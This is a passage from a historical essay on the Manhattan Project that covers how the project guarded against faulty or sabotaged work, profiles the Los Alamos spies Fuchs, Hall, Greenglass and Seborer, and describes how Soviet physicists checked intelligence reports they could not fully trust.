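It is also possible that no enemy agent ever tried to sabotage the project. In early 1944 the committee overseeing it reported that it had discovered no espionage by Germany or its allies, despite some "suspicious indications". A country that knew little about the project had little reason to send saboteurs. Perfect security and a complete lack of attempts would have produced the same record, so we can't judge from the record how good the security was. The plants delivered enough material and the bombs worked, so any sabotage that did happen failed to stop the project, though it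 could have caused some of the delays.

### Suppliers who did not know what a part was for

Splitting orders protected the Army's secrets but made faults harder to catch, because a supplier couldn't judge whether its goods suited their purpose. If the project's engineers had specified the wrong material, a company with decades of experience in that material couldn't have warned them.

The Army gave a supplier more information when it needed the supplier's judgment. Nichols recalled that for K-25, the Army told Allis-Chalmers which gas the pumps had to move and at what pressures, and the company designed the pumps itself. British scientists had thought nobody could make enough of them before 1947.

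DuPont also knew what it was building at Hanford, so it could question the scientists' specifications in a way that an uninformed contractor could not. The scientists wanted the reactor's tubes to be extremely straight. DuPont told Nichols that the sun's heat would distort the measurements, so it would have to build at night and keep the work covered, and that even then it couldn't make the tubes that straight. Nichols told the company to do the best it could. Near the end of the war or soon after, the graphite around the tubes swelled and bent them, and the engineers found a way to keep using them.

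Operators could do routine work better without knowing how their machines worked. Tennessee Eastman trained young women to run the Y-12 machines by turning a knob whenever a needle moved too far. Nichols told Lawrence that the women were producing more than his PhDs, and they won a contest between the two groups. According to Nichols, the scientists kept adjusting the controls because they wanted to know why the needle had moved. This lowered production, but it could also have led somebody to a fault that the instructions didn't cover.

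### Inspection, recalculation and parallel methods

Engineers tested many parts before using them. The reactors ran on pieces of uranium sealed in aluminum cans, and many of the early cans failed a vacuum test because of faulty welds. This kind of test can catch a deliberately bad weld as well as an accidental one, as long as the tester is honest and the damage affects what the test measures. K-25 needed tighter welds than ordinary pipework, so the project set up a school to teach welders better techniques, though training doesn't stop someone from making a bad weld on purpose.

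Scientists repeated their calculations as they learned more. In July 1943 Oppenheimer warned that a bomb would need three times as much fissionable material as previously estimated, and Groves agreed to double the size of Y-12. The physicists in Chicago revised the Hanford reactor so often that DuPont's chief engineer said he would accept no more changes. George Graves, a DuPont engineer, recalled in a Nuclear Museum interview that the company then had to accept another anyway, because it had every reason to think the plant wouldn't work without it.

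A second calculation can expose a planted error if different people do it from data they have checked themselves. If they start from the same bad figure, they will probably repeat the mistake, whether or not it was deliberate. The project sometimes brought in outsiders. Groves and his colleagues spent three days in New York with British scientists who argued that the K-25 process couldn't work. The Americans wanted their opinion on the mathematics and on whether such a plant could be controlled, but told them not to comment on what American industry could build.

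The project also pursued several methods at once. Groves told the Chicago scientists in October 1942 that time was worth more than money, so they should try more than one reactor design if none stood out. Chemists also worked on more than one method for extracting plutonium. DuPont chose one based on bismuth phosphate over another based on lanthanum fluoride. Staff at the Oak Ridge pilot plant later found that bismuth phosphate didn't suit one of the last stages but lanthanum fluoride did, and Hanford used lanthanum fluoride for that stage.

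A second method can keep a project going if a saboteur ruins the first, though it doesn't reveal the saboteur. By early 1945 Oak Ridge had given up some of this protection, because some of its enrichment plants were supplying partly enriched uranium to others. This raised output, but trouble in one plant could now reduce production at another.

### Hanford's spare capacity

Extra capacity saved the first Hanford reactor from a problem its designers had missed. The physicists' design had 1,500 tubes for uranium fuel. DuPont wanted about 2,000, on the principle that it never built anything without a factor of safety. Nichols recalled that the scientists took this as an insult to their intelligence, but the Army sided with DuPont.

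The reactor started up just after midnight on 27 September 1944 and ran at a higher power than any earlier reactor. About three hours later the power began to fall, and by the evening of the 28th the reactor had stopped. By the next morning it had restarted, and its power climbed to the earlier level and then fell again.

The cause was xenon 135, a gas that the reactor produced as it ran and that absorbed the neutrons sustaining the chain reaction. Once the reactor stopped, the xenon gradually decayed and the reaction could begin again. Nichols said that the scientists had misjudged how readily xenon absorbs neutrons. Loading fuel into the spare tubes made the reactor powerful enough to overcome the effect. The reactor discharged its first batch of irradiated uranium on Christmas Day, and Los Alamos received its first Hanford plutonium on 2 February 1945.

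Participants disagree about who deserves credit for the extra tubes. Nichols presents them as a victory for cautious engineers over confident scientists. Graves remembered that the Chicago scientists had asked for them. A Nuclear Museum profile of Graves credits the physicist John Wheeler with urging the change, and says that Graves insisted on a margin of error once he understood the physics. Babcock, a DuPont colleague, recalled in another Nuclear Museum account that he and Graves had to tell a senior manager that the reactor would probably fall short of its intended power. They proposed 2,004 fuel assemblies just as the shield blocks for the smaller design were ready to ship. So the margin seems to have come from a specific worry about the reactor's power as well as from general caution.

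Crawford Greenewalt, who coordinated DuPont's work with Chicago, said in the Nuclear Museum's *The Control Room* that the extra capacity was "the thing that saved us". It made up for the effect of xenon, which nobody had specifically planned for. It could also have made up for a deliberate error of about the same size, even if nobody discovered that the error was deliberate. It couldn't have covered a much larger error, or one that affected something other than the reactor's power.

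### The Trinity test

Even if every part passed inspection, the parts might not work together. This was a serious worry with implosion, which nobody had ever used to set off a nuclear explosion. The project planned to explode the test device inside a steel vessel called Jumbo, but dropped the idea shortly before the test. According to Invention & Technology's *A Few Words About This Picture*, Jumbo weighed 214 tons and was the heaviest thing ever shipped by rail. Workers finished assembling the vital components in a ranch house in the New Mexico desert, and observers in three bunkers about six miles away measured the energy released and how evenly the implosion had worked.

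The successful explosion on 16 July 1945 showed that the design was sound and that no contributor to that device had introduced a fatal fault, by accident or on purpose. The test did not require anyone to guess in advance where a fault might be. If the device had failed, the scientists could not have known from the failure alone which part was to blame or whether anyone had tampered with it.

The test also destroyed the device. The implosion bomb dropped on Nagasaki was a separate copy, so the project still had to rely on inspection and careful assembly for its parts. The uranium bomb had a different design. Field tests of prototypes in late 1944 had eased doubts about its mechanism, but the project never set off a complete uranium bomb before the attack on Hiroshima.

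## What Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass did, 1941–1949

At least four people at Los Alamos passed the laboratory's secrets to the Soviet Union. Soviet intelligence had placed none of them there. In early 1942 Moscow sent its officers in New York the names of leading American scientists to approach. According to the historian John Earl Haynes, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes's Interview*, the officers never made successful contact with any of them. Soviet prospects improved in 1944, when Britain and the US Army sent several Communists to work on the bomb. Wellerstein describes the Los Alamos spies as volunteers who did more or less their normal jobs while also working for the Soviet Union.

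### Fuchs in Britain and New York

Fuchs became a Communist as a student in Germany. His father, a Lutheran pastor who later became a Quaker, was well known there as a socialist speaker, and the Nazis persecuted the whole family. His father spent nine months in a concentration camp, and one of Fuchs's sisters killed herself after failing to escape the country. In Britain Fuchs earned doctorates from Bristol and Edinburgh. The British interned him for several months as a German national, and after his release he accepted Peierls's offer of war work in Birmingham without knowing what it was.

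The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy reprinted the part of Fuchs's 1950 confession that the prosecution had read in court. In it, Fuchs said that he decided to inform the Soviet Union when he learned the purpose of the work, and that he made contact through a member of the Communist Party. Accounts differ on when he began. Spartacus Educational dates his first delivery to September 1941, while a catalogue entry at The National Archives in London says he volunteered in 1942. Haynes, speaking from memory, said 1943, which is surely too late.

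Fuchs's controller in Britain was Ursula Beurton, another German Communist. She recalled that they never spent more than half an hour together. Two minutes would have been enough to hand over papers, but a short walk looked less suspicious than parting at once, and they both enjoyed the company.

Fuchs gave the Soviet Union more information over time. In The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, an extract from his signed statement, he says he first meant only to tell the Soviet authorities that work on an atomic bomb was under way. When they asked for more details, he agreed to supply them. For some time he concentrated on the results of his own research, which he could report without taking anyone else's papers.

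Fuchs came to New York with the British mission in December 1943. He worked on gaseous diffusion, the process that the K-25 plant at Oak Ridge would use to enrich uranium, and was one of three British scientists with access to all phases of that research at Columbia University. In *Oscar Seborer*, the Los Alamos historian Carr (2020) quotes a June 1945 form on which Fuchs wrote that he had developed the theory of the plant's control system and that Kellex, the company designing K-25, had extended and applied it. Carr also says that Fuchs worked at Oak Ridge, but the Joint Committee's staff and Haynes both place him in New York, where Kellex had its design office. He probably worked on the Oak Ridge plant without being stationed there.

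In Britain Fuchs had reported to the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. When he moved to America, the GRU handed him over to the rival service later known as the KGB, with instructions for the first meeting. Fuchs was to stand at an address in New York holding a book in one hand and a tennis ball in the other. His contact would wear gloves and carry a third glove. KGB officers complained to one another that they couldn't think of a dumber arrangement, since the two men were supposed to avoid notice.

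The man with three gloves was Harry Gold, a chemist from Philadelphia who had been carrying stolen industrial information for the Soviets since 1935. He and Fuchs met in February 1944 and several more times over the following months, and Fuchs gave him written, quantitative information on gaseous diffusion. Then Gold missed some meetings because he had too many other sources to look after. By the time he was free, Fuchs had left for Los Alamos and no longer knew whom to contact. The KGB lost track of Fuchs for months, until he visited his sister in Massachusetts.

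### Fuchs at Los Alamos and Harwell

Fuchs moved to Los Alamos in August 1944, according to the Joint Committee's staff, though they also reprint an official statement that gives the month as December. He joined Bethe's Theoretical Division and worked on implosion. Carr and McGehee (2021) write in *The fourth atomic spy* that he knew as much about the implosion bomb as anyone, because he played a major role in developing it. He wrote several laboratory reports alone and others with Bethe.

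Groves later described Fuchs as ranking just below the leaders of the British mission, a modest position that still gave him broad access. Oppenheimer wrote that members of the mission could see all information and all reports, even in areas where the mission played no direct part. Bethe told the FBI that Fuchs had never, as far as he knew, tried to draw confidential information out of colleagues, and hardly needed to ask questions to know what was going on.

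Gold traveled to Santa Fe to collect Fuchs's papers. During this period Fuchs explained the principle of the plutonium bomb's design, a disclosure he called "the worst I have done" in his statement. In April 1946 he attended a secret conference on the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that Edward Teller was promoting, according to a 1990 article reposted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025).

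Fuchs returned to Britain in June 1946 and soon headed theoretical physics at Harwell, the country's main atomic research laboratory, where he continued spying. By November 1947 he had already given the Soviet Union much of the atomic information protected by the wartime partners' common declassification rules. That month he went back to Washington as a British delegate to a conference where the partners discussed how to apply those rules.

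Fuchs's confidence in Soviet policy weakened after the war. He said he began to sift the information he handed over, but found it hard to say exactly when or how because the process "went up and down" with his inner struggles. He made his last delivery in February or March 1949. He then missed one meeting because he was ill and decided not to go to the next.

### How Fuchs explained himself

Fuchs said he had used Marxist philosophy to divide his mind into "two separate compartments". In one he made friends, helped people and was the kind of man he wanted to be. He could relax in company because he relied on the other compartment to take over if he came close to giving himself away. He later called this "a controlled schizophrenia". According to a radio report from the court, preserved by Bill Downs CBS (2017), he also compared himself to Jekyll and Hyde.

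His colleagues' memories fit this account. At Los Alamos he visited other scientists' homes about twice a week. When people talked about sharing scientific information internationally, he neither pressed for it nor held back. Bethe said that if Fuchs was a spy, "he played his role absolutely perfectly". His friendships seem to have been genuine, and they may have concealed his spying so well because he didn't have to pretend to enjoy his colleagues' company.

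Fuchs said that when he began spying, he had complete confidence in Soviet policy and believed that the Western Allies were deliberately letting Germany and the Soviet Union fight each other to death. He also expected the Soviet Union to build a new world in which he would take part. A Spectator Australia review of a biography by the physicist Frank Close mentions the broader justification that the science was too important to belong to one side alone.

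People who confess tend to present themselves favorably, and Haynes notes that Fuchs played down some of what he had done, especially in Britain after the war. But other evidence supports his claim that he spied for political reasons. He had risked his life as a Communist in Germany years before he knew anything worth selling. Although he repeatedly took small sums for expenses, the Joint Committee's staff did not consider the money an important inducement. They thought Soviet officers pressed token payments on their agents to compromise them, so that they could be blackmailed later. Wellerstein concludes that Fuchs's motive was entirely ideological.

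The committee's staff also suspected that Fuchs enjoyed his secret importance, that he wanted society to be as orderly as physics, and that too little contact with the liberal arts had left him morally immature. These theories would be hard to test, and some of them would also describe many physicists who never spied.

### Theodore Hall

Hall graduated from Harvard at eighteen, and his professors recommended him to the Manhattan Project. He was the youngest scientist at Los Alamos, where he worked on experiments for the plutonium bomb. As a scientist he had much wider access than a technician, but he was junior and had a much smaller part than Fuchs in designing the weapon.

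In October 1944, Hall, aged nineteen and on leave in New York, went looking for Soviet intelligence without having been recruited. Haynes told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that this took a lot of trouble, since a volunteer can't simply walk into an embassy and ask for the intelligence officer. Saville Sax, a Harvard friend who was a fervent Communist and aspiring writer, helped Hall and became his first courier. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*, the two set their meeting times with coded references to Walt Whitman's *Leaves of Grass*.

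In December 1944 Hall delivered a report on the progress of the plutonium bomb. According to the magazine, it was probably the first atomic secret to reach the Soviets from Los Alamos. Fuchs had been spying for about three years by then, but he was out of touch with the KGB during his first months at the laboratory, so Hall, who had only just volunteered, passed on information from there before he did.

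Hall's other courier was Lona Cohen, an American Communist who collected a sketch and documents from him in Albuquerque in August 1945. She hid the papers in a box of tissues. Agents at the station were questioning and searching passengers, so she pretended to have mislaid her ticket and let the police hold the box while she looked for it. They handed the box back as she left. In the fall of 1946 Hall enrolled at the University of Chicago.

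Hall said almost nothing in public about his motives for half a century. In 1997 he gave a written statement to Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel, who wrote a book about him. The Spokesman-Review reported that, in the statement, he said he had worried during 1944 about an American monopoly of atomic weapons "if there should be a postwar depression". He admitted no specific act of espionage. According to Kirkus Reviews, he conceded in interviews for the book that he had been naive about Stalin's Soviet Union.

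Wellerstein treats this explanation "with a bit of suspicion", because a concern for the balance of power was easier to express in 1997 than in 1944. He places Hall's motives somewhere between ideology and ego, and notes that the older Hall seemed to find his younger self brash and arrogant. Both men could be partly right. The worry about a depression sounds like something a left-wing student would have felt in 1944. Hall's family had suffered in the slump of the 1930s, and he had joined a Marxist club at Harvard. Someone inventing a justification after the Cold War would more likely have talked about nuclear deterrence. But many people at Los Alamos worried about what would happen after the war, and very few of them decided to settle the matter alone, as Hall did at nineteen.

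### David Greenglass

Greenglass was a machinist in his early twenties who had attended two technical colleges in New York without becoming an engineer. The Army drafted him and assigned him to the Special Engineering Detachment, a unit that supplied technically trained soldiers to the project. At Los Alamos he worked on molds for the bomb's conventional explosives. Carr counts him among the machinists the laboratory rated "semi-skilled" in early 1945, though he later became foreman of a machine shop.

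Greenglass's sister Ethel was married to Julius Rosenberg, an electrical engineer who ran a large network of industrial and scientific spies for the KGB. Rosenberg had already recruited Russell McNutt, an engineer at Kellex, but McNutt was less useful than the KGB had hoped because he had put money into a summer resort in upstate New York and refused to move to Oak Ridge. Then Greenglass's wife, Ruth, mentioned that her husband was working on a big secret project in New Mexico. Rosenberg had heard about the atomic project from his Soviet contacts and guessed that Greenglass was working on it.

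The Army had already identified Rosenberg as a Communist, so he couldn't safely go near Los Alamos. Ruth Greenglass could visit without raising suspicion because her husband, David, was a soldier there. The Rosenbergs recruited her, and on a trip to New Mexico she persuaded David to spy. He settled the arrangement with Rosenberg on his next leave in New York.

Greenglass did not know that he was working on an atomic bomb until that visit, when Soviet intelligence told him through Ruth. The Army had kept it from him under the need-to-know rule, as Groves intended.

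Gold visited Greenglass in June 1945, in an apartment that Ruth had rented in Albuquerque. Greenglass gave him sketches and written descriptions of his own work, a list of scientists at Los Alamos, and a list of people there who might agree to spy. He also gave him a diagram of the plutonium bomb with a written explanation. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) adds that he supplied a physical sample of one part.

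The diagram caused a sensation in court, but the Joint Committee's staff doubted that it had been of much value to the Soviets. A Soviet official once asked Greenglass for a mathematical formula connected with the explosives he helped to make, and he couldn't provide it. When Gold's superior sent him back to New Mexico to see Fuchs again, Gold offered to visit Greenglass too, but the superior told him it wasn't worthwhile. After the war, Soviet agents suggested that Greenglass study science to become a better source.

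Greenglass testified that the Rosenbergs had helped persuade him to spy. He had a strong reason to emphasize their influence, because he was cooperating with the prosecution, hoping to protect his wife and reduce his own sentence. But he was already a Communist, so they were not asking him to change sides. The committee's staff thought money might have been a distinct motive for him, but for none of the other known atomic spies. He willingly accepted $850 in all, a useful sum for an Army sergeant but small for the risk he took.

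### Oscar Seborer

For decades, Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass were the only publicly known spies at Los Alamos. In 2019 Klehr and Haynes confirmed a fourth, Oscar Seborer, whom the FBI had secretly identified in 1955. Seborer was born in New York in 1921, the youngest child of a family with close ties to the Communist Party. He studied electrical engineering before joining the Army, which sent him first to Oak Ridge and then, in December 1944, to Los Alamos.

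Seborer worked there as a technician on electrical equipment for the implosion bomb and for measuring explosions, and he helped monitor the ground shock from the Trinity test. The test's director, Kenneth Bainbridge, asked another group to lend Seborer back because he would be "extremely valuable".

The evidence that Seborer spied is convincing, but it reveals little about what he passed on. His contact was Isidore Needleman, a lawyer for the Soviet purchasing agency in New York. In 1955 Needleman confided in an old friend who was secretly an FBI informant. Needleman wrote on a scrap of paper that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb", then burned the paper. Notes from KGB archives describe a source at Los Alamos, code-named Godsend, who belonged to a group with two of his brothers. In 1947 Moscow wanted to know whether Godsend could get back into the laboratory. Seborer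 applied for a civilian job there that May and withdrew the application a month later.

According to the same KGB notes, the group "had hardly been used for work". Klehr and Haynes suggest Seborer may have supplied information to the GRU before the KGB took him over, which would explain why the Soviet authorities gave him a medal in 1964. Seborer left the United States in 1951 and died in Moscow in 2015. He never explained himself publicly, but a friend at his funeral said Seborer and his brother Stuart had remained Communists.

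Carr puts the value of Seborer's information roughly level with that of Greenglass, and rejects the *New York Times*'s January 2020 report that Seborer's knowledge "most likely surpassed" that of the other three. Seborer began at Los Alamos as a private, and Carr found nothing to suggest that he counted as scientific staff, so the need-to-know rule should have applied to him. He would have understood one set of electrical components very well, but known little or nothing about producing plutonium or enriching uranium, and not much about the physics of the weapon. Fuchs could attend meetings across the laboratory's divisions, knew something about the work of every major group, and had also worked on uranium production. Carr's second article, *The Story of Oscar Seborer, Atomic Spy* (2020), calls Fuchs "by far, the most damaging spy of wartime Los Alamos".

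Carr estimates what Seborer stole based on what he was allowed to see, but spies don't always stay within their authorized access. Greenglass's testimony indicates that he obtained information far beyond his assigned duties. Safes at Los Alamos could also be left open during working hours as long as an authorized person was watching them. Seborer may therefore have taken more than his job gave him access to. He would still have found it very hard to match Fuchs, who had legitimate access to nearly everything and understood it. Needleman's reference to a "formula" adds little, because he was a lawyer and the bomb had no single formula.

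### Why access mattered more than paper

Counting documents would miss most of the difference between Greenglass and Fuchs as sources. Greenglass gave Gold a diagram of the whole bomb, but the KGB soon lost interest in him. Fuchs could supply the figures and explain what they meant, and he could probably answer any further questions from Moscow.

The Joint Committee's staff claimed that every spy they studied had both the training and the access that major espionage required. They included Greenglass, but elsewhere in the same report they called him "a virtual layman" with no real scientific training. He is better treated as an exception, because he was willing and had some access, but his lack of training limited what he could do. Hall, whose spying the staff did not know about in 1951, had the training but saw less of the project than Fuchs did.

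Fuchs and Hall did not know about each other's spying, and according to Smithsonian magazine neither of them knew about Greenglass. The KGB compartmentalized its spies so that one who was caught couldn't name the rest. It broke this rule by sending Gold to both Fuchs and Greenglass on one trip, which had serious consequences in 1950. The separation also meant that Moscow's three sources, a senior theorist, a junior physicist and a machinist, could not have agreed on a story. Haynes calls this combination ideal for an intelligence service that had to worry about exaggeration or a double agent.

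### Whether the spies also corrupted the work

No public evidence shows that Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass or Seborer deliberately spoiled their work for the Manhattan Project. The evidence of good work is strongest for Fuchs, because so many capable people relied on his results. Kellex built on his theory for the diffusion plant. Bethe called Fuchs "one of the most valuable men in my division" even after the arrest had given him good reason to doubt Fuchs's work. According to Wellerstein, Bethe insisted that Fuchs had worked hard for the Americans, the British and the Russians alike, and the FBI seems to have found his insistence excessive.

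Fuchs had good reasons to do his job properly. He wanted the Soviet Union to have a working bomb, and what he sent came largely from his own and his colleagues' work. If he had put a false result into a Los Alamos report, he would have had to keep a correct version for Moscow and make sure nobody confused the two. He might also have lost his position if his work had been poor, and with it the access that made him useful. During the war, the United States and the Soviet Union were fighting the same enemy, so he could serve both without feeling that the two jobs conflicted.

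This reasoning is weaker for Hall. He said he wanted to prevent an American monopoly, and he could have pursued that aim either by helping the Soviets build a bomb or by hindering the Americans. He chose to help the Soviets, which gave him the same interest as Fuchs in an American design worth copying, but his stated goal did not by itself make him safe to rely on. Greenglass and Seborer left fewer traces of their work, but Greenglass became a foreman and Seborer's superiors competed for his time, which suggests that the superiors of both men found nothing wrong with their work.

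One of them may have done some damage that nobody noticed. After 1949 the authorities mainly wanted to know what the Soviet Union had learned. A technically qualified British official questioned Fuchs about the information he had passed, and the Joint Committee's staff estimated that he and three other spies had advanced the Soviet program by at least eighteen months. Such inquiries could easily miss a wrong figure in an old report. Fuchs's confession can't settle the matter either, because he was not fully candid about his spying.

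The bombs themselves are better evidence. Fuchs contributed most to the diffusion plant and to implosion, and both worked. Los Alamos kept assembling and improving implosion weapons after the war, so the people doing that work would have had to miss a serious planted error for years. A small error that wasted some time in 1944 could have gone unnoticed.

The hydrogen bomb is a harder case because the war was over by April 1946, and a Soviet sympathizer then had more reason to want American weapons research to fail. That month, a conference chaired by Teller and attended by Fuchs reviewed the existing ideas for "completeness and accuracy", but the ideas were wrong. *Spy's Role in Soviet H-Bomb Now Discounted*, a 1990 news report, describes errors and incomplete calculations that held back the American program in its early years, and attributes most of them to Teller and his colleagues. Fuchs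 left Los Alamos before anyone found the approach that worked, so he could give the Soviet Union only faulty ideas for a hydrogen bomb.

Those faults were honest mistakes by people who badly wanted the weapon to succeed, and nobody has accused Fuchs of planting them. Some of the best-qualified physicists in the country reviewed the work and missed them. The implosion bomb had been fully tested at Trinity, but in 1946 there was no hydrogen bomb to test. The conference would probably also have missed an equally subtle mistake that someone had introduced deliberately.

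As far as anyone knows, Fuchs never tried to make the work fail, so it is not known whether his fellow physicists would have recognized bad results from a man they liked and admired. Bethe had trusted Fuchs's physics, and nobody has shown that he was wrong to. After the arrest, Bethe told the FBI that he no longer knew whom he could ever trust, because he had always thought Fuchs absolutely loyal.

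## How Soviet scientists used reports they could not fully trust, 1943–1949

Bethe had worked with Fuchs for nearly two years and still misjudged him. The Soviet scientists who used Fuchs's reports knew much less about their source. In *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb*, Yuli Khariton, the physicist who led the design of the first Soviet bomb, told Higgins that nobody ever let him know where the information came from. He first heard of Fuchs when the British arrested him in 1950.

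Khariton and Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet program, were integrators, like Oppenheimer. But some of their most useful contributors were foreigners whom they could reach only through intelligence officers. Khariton could not rule out that those contributors were inventing their reports or passing on whatever American counterintelligence gave them. The Soviet program is the best-documented case from these years of people building on work they had good reason to doubt.

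### The fear of a trap

In July 1941 a British government committee, code-named MAUD, reported that an atomic bomb was feasible. John Cairncross, a British official who spied for the Soviet Union, had passed the report to Moscow by October, but nobody there acted on it. The historian David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, gives two reasons in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018). The German army was driving toward Moscow, and a weapon that would take years to build was no help against it. Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, also thought the material from his British agents was suspiciously good.

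Intelligence officers gave vivid accounts of Beria's distrust. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article about Holloway's book, quotes one who told a colleague that Beria had suspected disinformation from the beginning and thought the enemy wanted to lure the country into enormous spending on "work which had no future". Another former officer, quoted in The Independent, remembered Beria telling an adviser, "If this is disinformation, I'll put you all in the cellar."

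Intelligence veterans had a motive for blaming Beria, because their service had obtained the reports and the government had been slow to use them. However, Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, write that he treated the reports "with the utmost care" and sent Stalin a summary in the autumn of 1942 that discussed starting Soviet work. Beria could have done this while still fearing that the reports were a trap.

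His fear was reasonable, because acting on false reports would have diverted physicists, metal and electricity that the Soviet Union needed to fight Germany. Stalin acted only after hearing through a different channel that Germany was also working on a bomb. On 28 September 1942 he ordered a study of whether a uranium bomb was possible. The program stayed small for the rest of the war, mainly because the country had little to spare, and its small size also limited how much a deception could waste. Kurchatov's laboratory had about 100 people in 1944, including support staff.

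Kurchatov had already dealt with unreliable help from abroad. In August 1941 he joined a team in Sevastopol that was protecting warships from magnetic mines. British naval officers had arrived a few days before him to share their methods. A participant quoted by Kovalchuk and colleagues recalled that the British manuals contained major errors, and that nobody knew whether they were deliberate. Because the Soviet team understood the subject as well as the British did, it was able to find the errors and later make good use of the equipment the British had brought.

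### The few who read the reports

Kurchatov first saw the atomic intelligence in October or November 1942. Historians can now read the Russian translation of the MAUD report he received, along with his written assessment. He concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought. Because he couldn't question the report's authors, he judged them by the quality of their work and concluded that they were clearly very good physicists.

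In March 1943 Kurchatov wrote two long letters about the intelligence to Mikhail Pervukhin, a deputy premier. He wrote them by hand and made no copies, according to recollections by Khariton and Yuri Smirnov reprinted by Libmonster. Carnegie Quarterly quotes him telling Pervukhin that espionage had provided "very important guidelines for our research" and allowed the program to skip many laborious stages. In a September 1944 letter to Beria, published as *Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program* (1944), he said he had spent the past month on a preliminary study of 3,000 new pages. By then he trusted the reports enough to use them to argue for more money and staff. He described a concentration of scientific power abroad on a scale never seen before, and called the Soviet situation "completely unsatisfactory".

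These papers show that Kurchatov read the intelligence closely and thought it valuable. Accounts of what happened next rely much more on memory. *The Khariton version* (Khariton and Smirnov, 1993) states that the Soviet Union, unlike the United States, kept no historical record of its atomic project.

At first the authorities did not let Kurchatov show the reports to other scientists. Instead, he proposed promising lines of research and raised ideas in meetings and seminars. His colleagues investigated these independently. Many assumed that another secret group was working on the same problems, and Kurchatov gained a reputation for brilliant scientific intuition. Khariton later saw some of the material. A few others who ran major branches of the work, such as Isaak Kikoin in uranium enrichment, also seem to have learned a good deal about Western progress.

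A useful side effect of this secrecy was that physicists couldn't be tempted to adjust their results to match an answer they didn't know existed. Their work was still not fully independent, since Kurchatov had used the intelligence to decide what they should study. They also repeated work partly because of the secrecy, not just because of distrust. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that the scientists "had to redo everything" because they couldn't cite a stolen report as their reason for believing something.

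### Checking the American design

Fuchs supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Khariton remembered a cross-section of the bomb as especially helpful. "We had sketches, but we did not have all the calculations," he told Higgins. He and his colleagues repeated all the American sums to make sure the drawings were not disinformation. He was 89 when he said this, but Holloway's book gives a similar account. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Khariton's group had to check everything because it could not be sure Fuchs's description was completely reliable.

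Khariton and the other physicists with access to the sketches had at first been reluctant to use them, because they were already working on their own design. The Trinity test and the attacks on Japan settled the question in favor of using the sketches, by showing that the American bomb worked. Relations with the United States were also getting worse, and Stalin wanted a bomb as soon as possible.

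The American explosions showed Soviet scientists that a complete design worked before they had tested a bomb themselves. But the sketches in Moscow could still have misrepresented that design, because somebody could have changed an important figure or Fuchs could have copied one wrongly. Khariton's calculations checked for such errors.

Soviet physicists couldn't check every report by calculation. Fuchs reported a property of plutonium that strongly affected the choice of design, but they had no plutonium in which to measure it. For a while they could only believe him or wait, while they developed the means to check for themselves. One team in Kurchatov's laboratory measured basic nuclear quantities. A particle accelerator that started up in September 1944 produced traces of plutonium for study, and an experimental reactor followed in December 1946.

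Kurchatov had insisted on such checks before the war. When two of his graduate students detected uranium atoms splitting without an outside trigger, he demanded a control experiment. They repeated their measurements at night in a Moscow metro station, deep enough underground to rule out cosmic rays as the cause.

Peter Kapitsa, perhaps the Soviet Union's most eminent physicist, complained to Stalin in November 1945 that the program was "merely trying everything the Americans did, instead of finding our own way". He thought the American way was long and expensive. Khariton supported copying. He had a personal reason to prefer a design that had already been tested successfully, because he expected that he and his colleagues would suffer badly if their first bomb failed.

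### What agreement between Fuchs and Hall could prove

Fuchs and Hall both reported on the plutonium bomb, each unaware of the other. If both described the same unexpected detail, Moscow could be fairly confident that neither had made it up. To fake such a match, American counterintelligence would have had to control both men and keep their stories consistent, or plant false papers inside Los Alamos where both would find them. Those papers would also have misled the people building the bomb.

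But both men got their information from the same laboratory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each spy had a one in ten chance of working for the Americans, and that the two chances were unrelated. The chance that both did would be one in a hundred. Suppose also that Los Alamos had a one in twenty chance of having made a serious mistake without noticing. Two honest spies would both report the mistake as fact, and adding more honest spies at the same laboratory would not reduce that risk.

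Shortly before the Trinity test in 1945, Beria received a summary of several agents' reports. According to Holloway's Atomic Heritage Foundation interview, it gave the test date as 10 July and the expected yield as 5,000 tons of conventional explosive. The test took place on 16 July, and the first Soviet bomb, which followed the same design, released about four times the predicted energy. The agents probably reported honestly what people at Los Alamos expected, but those people were wrong.

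Even the Soviet physicists' own work was less independent than it looked. In 1941 Khariton and his colleague Yakov Zeldovich calculated that a bomb would need a surprisingly small amount of enriched uranium, the same conclusion the British had secretly reached. Both calculations drew on a paper that Peierls, the physicist who later recruited Fuchs, had published in a Cambridge journal. The paper's method turned out to be sound, but if it had contained a subtle mistake, both groups could have repeated the mistake without ever communicating.

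Soviet intelligence also looked for other people to ask. In 1945 a Soviet physicist questioned Niels Bohr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, and Kurchatov evaluated his answers, according to The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB*. The Russian intelligence service denies that Bohr was an agent. In August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project. Kurchatov's team could compare it with the secret material, but the report relied on the same American scientists.

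The Trinity test had already ruled out the most serious kind of shared mistake about the plutonium bomb, an error that would stop it from working, but nobody had yet tested a hydrogen bomb.

### The hydrogen bomb reports

In 1948 Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence an account of the April 1946 conference at Los Alamos, including its mistaken ideas for a hydrogen bomb. The Soviet leadership responded by setting up two groups to investigate, one under Zeldovich and one under the physicist Igor Tamm. Only Zeldovich's group received Fuchs's material.

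According to the New York Review of Books, Kurchatov asked Tamm to check the calculations of Zeldovich's group. Tamm and his students concluded that the design would not work. One of the students, Andrei Sakharov, then proposed a different idea. Holloway has found no evidence that Sakharov got it from intelligence. Both groups eventually worked on it, and the Soviet Union tested the result in August 1953.

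Khariton told Higgins that the intelligence officers who supplied the American hydrogen bomb material "did not realise it was all wrong". In a secret 1952 memorandum, quoted in *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990), Bethe had guessed that a Soviet program based on Fuchs's information "must have led to the same failure" as the American one.

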